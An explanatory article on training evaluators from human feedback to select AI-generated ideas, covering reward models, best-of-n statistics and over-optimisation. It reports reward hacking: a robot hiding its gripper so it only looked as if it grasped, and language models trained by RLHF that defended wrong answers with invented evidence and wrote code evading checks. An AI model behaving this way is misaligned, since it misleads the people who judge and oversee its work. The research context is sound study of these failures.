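# Can AI systems learn to select good ideas from human feedback on their own generated ideas?

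## What it means for a system to choose among its own ideas

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, music, computer code and research proposals on request, and each additional candidate costs very little. Most candidates are poor, so a system's value depends partly on whether it or its user can find the few good ones. Researchers train models to select them using human feedback, which can be ratings people give when asked or choices they make anyway. If a model learned to select well enough, the system's selected work might be better than what people usually produce, even if its average output remained worse.

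In one informal experiment, the experimenter asked a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue it) for three solutions to a hard problem such as climate change. The model picked the most interesting one, wrote three variations on it, and picked again, for ten rounds. The experimenter thought none of the resulting ideas were great, mainly because the model seemed unable to recognise promising ideas on a problem that nobody had solved. The experimenter granted that the proposals may also have been too weak to begin with, and one person's impression of the output is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

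Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, ran a more controlled loop. A language model wrote recipes for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest, a scoring model scored them on a contest-style rubric, and the best ones went into the prompt for the next round. Four language models then rated the final recipes for creativity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.92 after five rounds, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30. Compared with a single round, repeated search raised the rubric score from 4.00 to 4.71 but left the creativity rating at about 4.1, because the scorer was not measuring creativity. Changing the scorer had more effect than adding rounds, and the smaller of the two scoring models led to higher creativity ratings.

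In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known account of creativity as variation followed by selection, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) traces this view back to Alexander Bain in 1855 and explains that a variation is "blind" if its creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be, even if it is not random. Simonton scores an idea's creativity as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is its usefulness, and v is how far the creator already knew that usefulness, all between 0 and 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. A routine solution that comes to mind at once and that the creator knows will work scores 0 and does not need selection. The more creative an idea is, the less its creator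 could have known about its usefulness, and the more it depends on selection. Creators can select ideas by trying them out or by mentally checking them against their beliefs about the world.

Gabora (2013) thinks this is the wrong theory for creative work. Gabora argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria for judging the next, so Picasso never judged them all by one standard. The objection also applies to machines, since a trained evaluator normally applies the same standard to every candidate.

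### From comparisons to a score

In a system that selects among its own ideas, the generator is the model that produces the candidates, such as the recipe writer. The evaluator is the model that scores or compares them, such as the one applying the contest rubric. In both loops above, the evaluator was a general-purpose language model following instructions and relying on whatever judgement it had picked up from its training text. The alternative is to train an evaluator for the job on a record of what people prefer.

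That record comes in two forms, stated feedback and observed choices. Stated feedback is ratings or comparisons that people give when asked. For example, a contractor watches two clips of a robot and says which is better. Observed choices are things people did anyway, such as voting for a story on the discussion site Reddit. With stated feedback, researchers can ask the question they have in mind, but somebody has to collect the answers. Observed choices already exist in bulk, but they reflect other things besides quality, such as how early a story was posted.

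Training starts from preference pairs, each with two candidates and a record of which one people preferred. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit. Both stories in a pair answered the same writing prompt, and the one with more votes counted as preferred. The dataset's makers had filtered the pairs by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length, which removes some of the noise in the votes.

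The evaluator usually begins as an ordinary language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard conversion. Engineers replace the model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number as a score. The earlier layers turn the text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta), and the new layer learns how much weight to give each one in the score. Training also adjusts the rest of the model.

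Nobody tells the evaluator what the right score is. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the evaluator scores story A at 2 and story B at 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the story people actually chose. The penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program adjusts the evaluator's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, which raises the preferred story's score and lowers the other's, and then moves on to the next pairs.

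The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and no threshold above which an idea is good. An evaluator trained this way can rank a thousand proposals for cutting emissions without showing that all of them are useless. If the two answers in each training pair respond to the same prompt, as in the Reddit pairs, scores are also not comparable across prompts.

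The last step is to test the evaluator on pairs it has not seen. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the preferred member, and guessing gives 50%. It is one way to measure taste, the ability to tell which works are good before any test. The largest evaluator that Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes reached 79% on 1,000 held-out pairs. That evaluator reads both stories together and answers A or B, rather than giving scores. Because such a model can come to favour whichever story is first, the researchers trained it on every pair in both orders.

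### Two uses of an evaluator

The simpler use is best-of-n. The generator produces n candidates, the evaluator scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The generator does not change, and each finished work takes n attempts. Gary Cziko's book chapter *Universal Selection Theory* illustrates the limits of choosing from a fixed stock with a person who has ten keys to a locked room and can't get in if none of them fits. Cziko contrasts this with cumulative selection, in which the best variants from each round become the starting point for the next. The climate loop used cumulative selection with three candidates per round.

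The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator. The generator writes an answer, the evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm shifts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After many repetitions the generator produces by habit the sort of thing that it would earlier have hit on only now and then. An evaluator in this role is a reward model. Liu and colleagues give the usual goal of the training as

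average score − τ × (distance from the original generator)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities have moved apart, and τ sets how heavily that movement counts. Without the second term, the generator may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the score rises while real quality falls. This is over-optimisation, and it limits what either use of an evaluator can gain.

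### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers trained evaluators on human comparisons before anyone applied them to chatbots at scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. The mathematics also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which capped the predicted probability that a person would prefer either clip at 95%. Meanwhile, the robot practised to raise its score from the current reward model, and the system drew new pairs from its latest attempts, favouring those for which several copies of the reward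 model gave different predictions.

After the researchers had made 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot had by then practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, and that writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a flip that the company considered less elegant.

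People cannot easily demonstrate a backflip by steering the joints of a one-legged robot, or define one in a formula, but they can see which of two attempts is closer. One aim of Christiano and colleagues was to handle tasks like this, where people can recognise the desired behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. This gap between recognising and demonstrating is the best reason to think that human feedback could help a system surpass the people who give it. Readers, for example, can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either.

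The method is still limited by what the judges can see. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. OpenAI described the method as only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. A backflip suits the method unusually well because it takes only a second or two and people can easily see whether it worked, while a proposal for cutting emissions takes far longer to play out and its success is harder to see.

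### The system's own work and other people's

Every clip in the backflip experiment came from the robot being trained, while the Reddit stories came from human writers. Feedback on either kind of work can train an evaluator, and feedback on human work is appealing largely because so much of it already exists in votes, purchases and citations. But an evaluator learns whatever separates preferred from rejected work in the pairs it sees, and those differences may not indicate quality in other work. Among human stories, polished sentences may go with a carefully built plot, because writers who take care with one often take care with the other. A language model can write polished sentences for any plot, so an evaluator that relied on polish would judge human stories well but the model's stories badly.

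Raychev and colleagues state that their 79% figure concerns human-written stories and does not establish reliable preferences among machine-written ones. They also compared smaller evaluators in both settings, using the large evaluator as the reference. Evaluators that reasoned in words before deciding agreed with the reference more often on human-written stories. But when both kinds were used to train story generators, the evaluators that answered immediately produced the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons. This shows that a ranking of evaluators on human work need not hold for machine work. It is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because the reference was also a model, trained on Reddit votes, and the two kinds of evaluator differed in training method.

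A reward model trained only on a clumsy simulated robot's attempts learns that robot's faults and has no basis for ranking two gymnasts. Feedback on a system's own output also goes out of date as the system improves. Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Pong using a reward model that learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, with a program standing in for the human judge. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

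The difference matters more for a system meant to go beyond human work. A collection of human work contains nothing better than the best that people have done, so an evaluator trained on it has to extrapolate when it judges anything better, which is when its judgment would be most valuable. Feedback on the system's own output can cover better work if the system sometimes produces it and the people judging it notice that it is better.

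### Three senses of outperforming humans

"Outperforming humans" can mean that a system chooses better than human judges do. To test this, the system and people must judge the same pairs against a shared target, such as which of two stories later won more votes. The 79% score on Reddit stories is not evidence of this without a human score on the same pairs.

It can also mean that people prefer the system's work to human work when they compare the two. A system can meet this standard without being a good judge of ideas, since people might prefer a strong generator's first attempt.

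The remaining sense is better results on a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a bridge carries more load, a program runs faster, or a proof turns out to be correct. In an early case, the 2017 project's game-playing systems learned from human feedback without access to the game score, and OpenAI described their performance as sometimes superhuman.

A system can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The gripper that hid the object looked right to the people judging it but held nothing. The recipes fall outside all three senses. Language models rated the machine's recipes at about 3.9 for creativity, compared with 3.64 for a sample of 30 human entries that included the winner. No person compared the two sets, and Anderson and colleagues caution that their ratings are better evidence of how language models judge recipes than of how people would judge the food.

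## How much better choosing can make the ideas

Whether selection can lift a system's work above human work depends partly on how much the evaluator adds to the generator's average. A short formula gives a first estimate. Suppose that candidates' quality and scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. The expected gain from best-of-n is then

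gain = r × σ × m(n)

The gain is the expected quality of the chosen candidate minus the generator's average. The correlation between score and true quality, r, is 0 for an evaluator that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The standard deviation of the candidates' quality is σ. The factor m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

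The top score among n candidates is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean score. The winner's quality is less exceptional than its score, because a candidate can win through a lucky error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show how much less exceptional it is when the score equals quality plus independent normal error. On average, the share of a score advantage that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. That share equals r², and the standard deviation of the scores is σ/r, so the winner's expected advantage in quality is r² × (σ/r) × m(n), or r × σ × m(n).

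Each additional candidate helps less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that the best of n draws beats, on average, a fraction n/(n + 1) of what the generator produces, which is about 99% for 100 draws and 99.9% for 1,000. But the bell curve thins out so quickly that going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to m(n), and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. With a million candidates, m(n) is 4.86, about 50% more than with a thousand.

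Doubling r doubles the gain, so improving the evaluator does not have the diminishing returns that adding candidates does. An evaluator with r = 0.75 choosing among 10 candidates gains 1.15σ. One with r = 0.31 choosing among 1,000 gains 1.00σ, and would need about 6,000 candidates to match that 1.15σ.

Selection also adds less when the generator's candidates are similar, because σ is smaller. The final result depends on the generator's average too. If that average is 2σ below typical professional work, a perfect evaluator needs about 30 candidates to reach the professional level, while one with r = 0.61 needs more than 1,000.

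### Reading the correlation from pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy rather than r, but one converts into the other. For two candidates picked at random, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The evaluator chooses correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

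Turned round, r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)), with angles in radians. The table gives the resulting gains in units of σ.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 71% | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With 100 candidates, even an accuracy of 60% improves the chosen idea by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation. Raising the accuracy to 71% doubles the gain.

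Converting accuracy to r this way requires pairs picked at random, but many benchmarks keep only clear-cut pairs, which makes r look too high. For example, an evaluator with r = 0.5 is right on 67% of random pairs, but on 76% of the half with the larger differences in quality, and the formula converts 76% to r = 0.73. Raychev and colleagues measured 79% accuracy on Reddit stories, which would convert to r = 0.79. But those pairs were filtered by vote margin, so the evaluator's correlation with votes across all stories is probably lower.

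Noisy labels have the opposite effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and added the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. About 34% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the large model's scores, so even a perfect evaluator would have agreed with only about 66% of them. In both cases, accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so r is a correlation with true quality only if the labels record true quality.

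### A ceiling set by the judges

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, doubt that human labels do this for the ideas that matter most. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. In training on human feedback, a person judges an action before its consequences are known. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement.
2. The reward therefore depends on how good the person expects the action to be, not on how well it works.
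3. A strategy that works better than people expect earns no extra reward.
4. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the system never settles on the better strategy.

They conclude that relying on prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. For example, they suggest that a system trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits living in things. People got past such ideas by running experiments and observing the results.

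Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging the cake, as were the language models that rated recipes for Anderson and colleagues.

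The distinction makes the argument much stronger in some fields than in others. When a listener says which of two tunes is more enjoyable, the rating is close to a grounded reward, because enjoyment is a large part of what the composer wanted. A reviewer who scores a research proposal is predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so the score is further from a grounded reward.

Even where judges do prejudge, the argument shows only that a system can't learn to prefer ideas whose merit the judges miss. What the system can learn is limited by what the judges can recognise, which, as with the backflip, may be well beyond what they can produce.

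A machine can also choose from far more candidates. Suppose a designer and a machine judge equally well, with r = 0.5, and their ideas have the same average quality and spread. The designer gains 0.77σ by choosing from 10 ideas, while the machine gains 1.62σ by choosing from 1,000. The machine does better only because it has more ideas to choose from, and a designer whose average idea was 0.85σ better would match it.

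An evaluator can also learn from many judges at once, and their combined judgment can be better than any one judge's.

### Private errors and shared errors

A judge may misjudge a work because they are tired or dislike sonnets. Judges may also share an error, such as believing that longer reports are more thorough. Averaging many judges' ratings cancels the individual errors but not the shared ones.

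Suppose that quality has variance 1, the judges' shared error has variance 1 and each judge's private error has variance 2. One judge's scores then have variance 4, and their correlation with quality is 1/√4 = 0.5. A perfect model of the crowd's average has no private error, so its scores have variance 2 and r = 1/√2, or 0.71. Choosing the best of 100 candidates gains 1.25σ in quality with the single judge and 1.77σ with the model. To match the model, the single judge would have to choose from about 3,000 candidates. Pairwise accuracy rises from 67% with the single judge to 75% with the model, so the model judges ideas better than any of the people who trained it.

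Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. With ten judges, r is already 0.67, and it never passes 0.71 however many are added. Without the shared error, r would approach 1 and best-of-100 would gain 2.51σ. Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore still applies, as a limit set by the mistakes people share.

A crowd benefits from judges who make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites evidence that groups of people are more accurate when their judgements are less correlated, even if their members are individually no better. It also reports that a program that learned how much weight to give each language model's answer favoured models whose errors differed from the others', rather than the most accurate ones.

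An experiment on computer programs gives a rough estimate of how much error judges share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), students had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with one another and at 0.49 with actual correctness. In the model above, the crowd's correlation with quality is the single judge's correlation divided by the square root of the correlation between judges, so pooling unlimited ratings would raise r from 0.49 to only 0.62. This estimate is crude because the model assumes a bell curve, while a program is either correct or not.

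### Models that outperform the people who trained them

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors particular to individual players cancelled out in chess. The researchers trained language models on human games from the website Lichess, keeping only players below a certain rating, then measured the models' ratings in games against a chess engine. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

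The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each move. At the normal setting, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data did, including their blunders. Near zero, it always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among those players. If each weak player blunders in a different way, the vote removes the blunders. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions.

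A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Taking a vote among 1500-rated players does not find what they collectively miss. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

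In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the experts were simulated and wrote about invented facts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experimenters made the experts' errors independent, but they note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

They describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from, even if the experts' errors are not independent. It can learn each subject from the experts who know it, provided that people write more about what they understand. It can also combine a fact known only to one expert with a fact known only to another to answer a question that neither could. The first way also applies to collecting feedback, because votes are more informative if people vote mainly on work they are competent to judge.

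Both studies trained models to imitate what people produced, not to predict what they preferred. The statistics of averaging are the same for a model that predicts preferences, but these results do not measure how much of the error in human taste is individual rather than shared.

### When a higher score means worse work

Gao and colleagues found that with real evaluators, adding candidates eventually makes the choice worse, whereas in the selection formula more candidates always help at least a little. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs, and used each to select among as many as 60,000 answers. As the number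 of answers grew, the true score of the selected answer first rose and then fell, even though the evaluator's own score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the true gain fitted the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the generator's ordinary ones. It grows slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast over-optimisation eats the improvement away. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues had chosen the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

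Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so they tolerated stronger selection. Evaluators of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the second d in the formula. Penalizing the generator for moving away from its original version had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the best achievable result, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Training a generator directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, does not avoid the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods.

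Independent normal errors cannot cause the fall. They only make quality rise more slowly than the score, which r already accounts for. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the evaluator learns that length is good, which holds until the generator produces answers far longer than any person would want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery and, in pictures, high-contrast artefacts among the traits that generators exaggerate in this way. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to be reliable on the kinds of answers optimisation will search, not just good at predicting existing labels.

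The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 10 above average most likely has 5 extra units of quality and an error of 5. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but not vanishingly so, the candidate is most likely ordinary and has a huge error. In that case, a more extreme winning score is weaker evidence of quality.

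Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high score without being any better than before training, even with a penalty on its distance from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimisation can keep raising quality. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

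*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how best-of-n behaves when quality has an upper limit. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the chosen candidate's quality keeps improving towards that limit as n grows. If the errors have somewhat fatter tails (the Laplace distribution), quality levels off, and if they are heavy-tailed, it falls all the way back to the generator's average. A higher correlation between score and quality delays this fall but doesn't prevent it. Even normal errors can do harm if the evaluator is least consistent about bad work, because the most overrated candidates are then bad ones. In simulations of that case, best-of-n could do worse than picking at random, and in one failing setup the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

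Pairwise accuracy can miss such failures because it averages over all candidates, while best-of-n depends on the few with the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. But Gui and colleagues found the problem uncommon in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with up to 32 candidates. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. One of those models did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. A much larger one, with 340 billion parameters, made the results worse starting at two candidates. Low pairwise accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a statistic designed for the purpose, so it is still a useful warning, though high accuracy doesn't guarantee that selection will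 work.

More training data raises the peak gain, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true gain each achieved with up to 8,192 candidates. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. In their mathematical argument, they assume that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, which is too pessimistic for an evaluator that learns general features of good work. The law's close fit to the experiments is better evidence, although the experiments again used a model in place of human judges.

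### What fresh feedback repairs

The obvious fix is to retrain the evaluator on comparisons of the generator's new output, as in the Pong experiment. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a freshly trained evaluator, adds β × d × log k to the final gain. Fresh feedback recovers some of the gain lost to over-optimisation, but it does not change α, so ordinary noise in the evaluator still reduces the gain.

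Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four such rounds with small language models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the evaluators came closer to the judge's preferences. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new evaluator on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

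Another remedy uses no new labels. Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweighted the old comparisons to correct for the shift in what the generator produces. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, the retrained evaluators were more accurate and led to better generators.

Retraining the evaluator can also reinforce its mistakes, because the generator's output determines what it learns next. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), a generator produced answers that the evaluator overrated, and retraining on those answers strengthened the mistake. In small-scale tests, this was most likely when the evaluator was too simple to represent what people wanted. The researchers prevented it by penalising the generator for answers that would lead the next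 evaluator to overrate them. They tested this penalty on a language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Work that looks right and is not

New comparisons from the same judges still contain the error those judges share. The experiments of Gao, Wolf and their colleagues could not show this, because they replaced people with a model whose judgments were correct by definition. Wen and colleagues used real people and tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote the programs that the students checked.

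The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using reward models built from human judgements for the questions. They had too few human ratings of the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students tended to try only a couple of simple ones. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs accepted rose by 18 points.

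The trained models had become better at appearing correct. They defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually check for. An evaluator that predicted these judges perfectly would have rewarded this behavior, and adding more judges who worked the same way would not have helped.

The judges' error depended on how they worked. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. More careful judging would therefore have caught many of the mistakes, and a full set of tests could replace the judges' opinion of the programs.

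## Pictures: learning from which image people pick

People can compare two pictures in a few seconds, so researchers have collected far more feedback on pictures than the 900 comparisons behind the backflip. Two evaluators from 2023, PickScore and HPSv2, learned from choices between machine-made pictures. PickScore's data came from visitors to a web application who typed a description of the picture they wanted and picked one of the two images that came back. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the collection at more than 500,000 images. For HPSv2, annotators made 798,000 judgements of about 434,000 pairs. PickScore's visitors chose between pictures they had requested themselves, so their feedback is closer to an observed choice than the annotators' judgements are.

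Both evaluators started from CLIP, a model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers that are similar when the text describes the picture. The evaluator's score measures how similar the lists are. Training on preference pairs raised the scores of preferred pictures and lowered those of rejected ones, so the score now reflects both whether a picture fits the prompt and whether people like how it looks. Newer evaluators start from larger models. HPSv3 (2025), which learned from 1.5 million pairs, uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) with 7 billion parameters.

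*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these evaluators and its own, DiNa-LRM, on four collections of human choices. DiNa-LRM is built from an image generator and scores pictures in the compressed form that the generator works on. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Evaluator | ImageReward pairs | HPSv2 pairs | HPSv3 pairs | GenAI-Bench pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
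| PickScore (2023) | 63 | 79 | 66 | 70 | 69 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 66 | 83 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| UnifiedReward (2025) | 64 | 83 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 67 | 85 | 76 | 71 | 75 |
| DiNa-LRM (2026) | 62 | 84 | 75 | 69 | 72 |

If the formula from the previous section held for these pairs, going from PickScore to HPSv3 would raise r from about 0.57 to 0.70, and the gain from best-of-100 from 1.4σ to 1.8σ. These estimates are rough because the test pairs are not random draws from one generator. Accuracy also depends at least as much on the pairs as on the evaluator. HPSv3 is right on 85% of the pairs in one collection and 67% in another. A version of UnifiedReward that reasons in words before scoring averaged 70%, three points lower than the ordinary version.

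Evaluators trained on picture preferences do not always beat general-purpose models. Yuan and colleagues asked volunteers to judge 500 pairs of pictures in which a generator had filled in a missing region. The trained evaluators HPSv2 and PickScore agreed with the volunteers 82% and 80% of the time, while GPT-4, following written criteria, agreed 86% of the time.

Like the Reddit result, these figures lack a human score on the same pairs. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a human comparison, but for a narrower question. Five people checked 400 pictures, each against one stated requirement of its prompt. They agreed with one another 92% of the time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their majority verdict 83% of the time. A typical annotator would have matched that verdict more often than the model did.

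### A training run that over-optimised HPSv2

Wang and colleagues used HPSv2 as the reward model for FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The generator makes eight pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program computes for each picture

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

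Training then makes pictures with a positive advantage more probable and pictures with a negative one less probable.

The HPSv2 score rose throughout the run, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely over-saturated. On a 600-prompt test in which Gemini checked whether pictures contained what the prompt described, the generator scored 61.3 before training and 58.8 after. Three evaluators not used in training, including PickScore, still scored the trained generator's pictures higher than the original's. Checking one evaluator against another can therefore miss over-optimisation if both have learned the same mistakes.

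Wang and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. HPSv2 gives nearly identical scores to similar pictures made from one prompt. Suppose four of the eight score 0.300 and the other four 0.302. The standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0.2 and 0.4. So a difference caused only by noise, or by a slight bias towards strong colour, changes the generator as much as a large difference in quality would.

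Their alternative, also called Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A different evaluator compares the pictures two at a time, covering all 28 pairs in the group of eight. Each picture's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Picking the better picture is easier than putting a reliable number on a small difference. A generator trained this way scored 69.5 on the 600 prompts, and its pictures did not become over-saturated. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, the generator still scored 67.9.

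Pref-GRPO changed both the evaluator and the form of the reward, so the researchers ran a control that changed only the form of the reward. A generator trained on UnifiedReward's scores had drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and turning those scores into win rates removed much of that drift. But the result on the 600 prompts rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Pref-GRPO reached 69.5, so most of its improvement came from the evaluator that compares pictures directly.

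The control also suggests that amplified differences are not the whole explanation. Win rates amplify small differences too, since a picture that scores 0.001 more than another gets a full win. But they give no extra reward for winning by a wide margin, so a picture with an extremely high score has less influence on the generator. In a group of eight, a single outlier can have an advantage of 2.6 with raw scores, while the top picture in a ranking without ties gets 1.5 with win rates.

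### Bright, crowded and glossy pictures

Over-saturation is one of several biases that training can exaggerate. Yuan and colleagues had two generators fill in each missing region in 16 ways, used an evaluator to pick the best and worst results, and trained the generators on those pairs. BrushNet moved towards bright light, crowded compositions and vivid colours when the evaluator was HPSv2, and towards dim light, simple compositions and muted colours when it was PickScore. GPT-4 rated the HPSv2 version 79 for brightness, 83 for composition and 81 for colour, and the PickScore version 74, 75 and 71. The other generator, FLUX.1 Fill, showed the same pattern, but the differences were only about a point.

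The researchers attributed these biases to the training data. They had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs of pictures from each evaluator's training set. In HPSv2's data, the preferred pictures scored 3.6 points higher than the rejected ones for composition and 4.1 points higher for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.2 and −0.2. The training data plausibly explains HPSv2's bias towards busy, colourful pictures. It explains PickScore's results less well, because differences near zero would do little to teach an evaluator to reward muted pictures.

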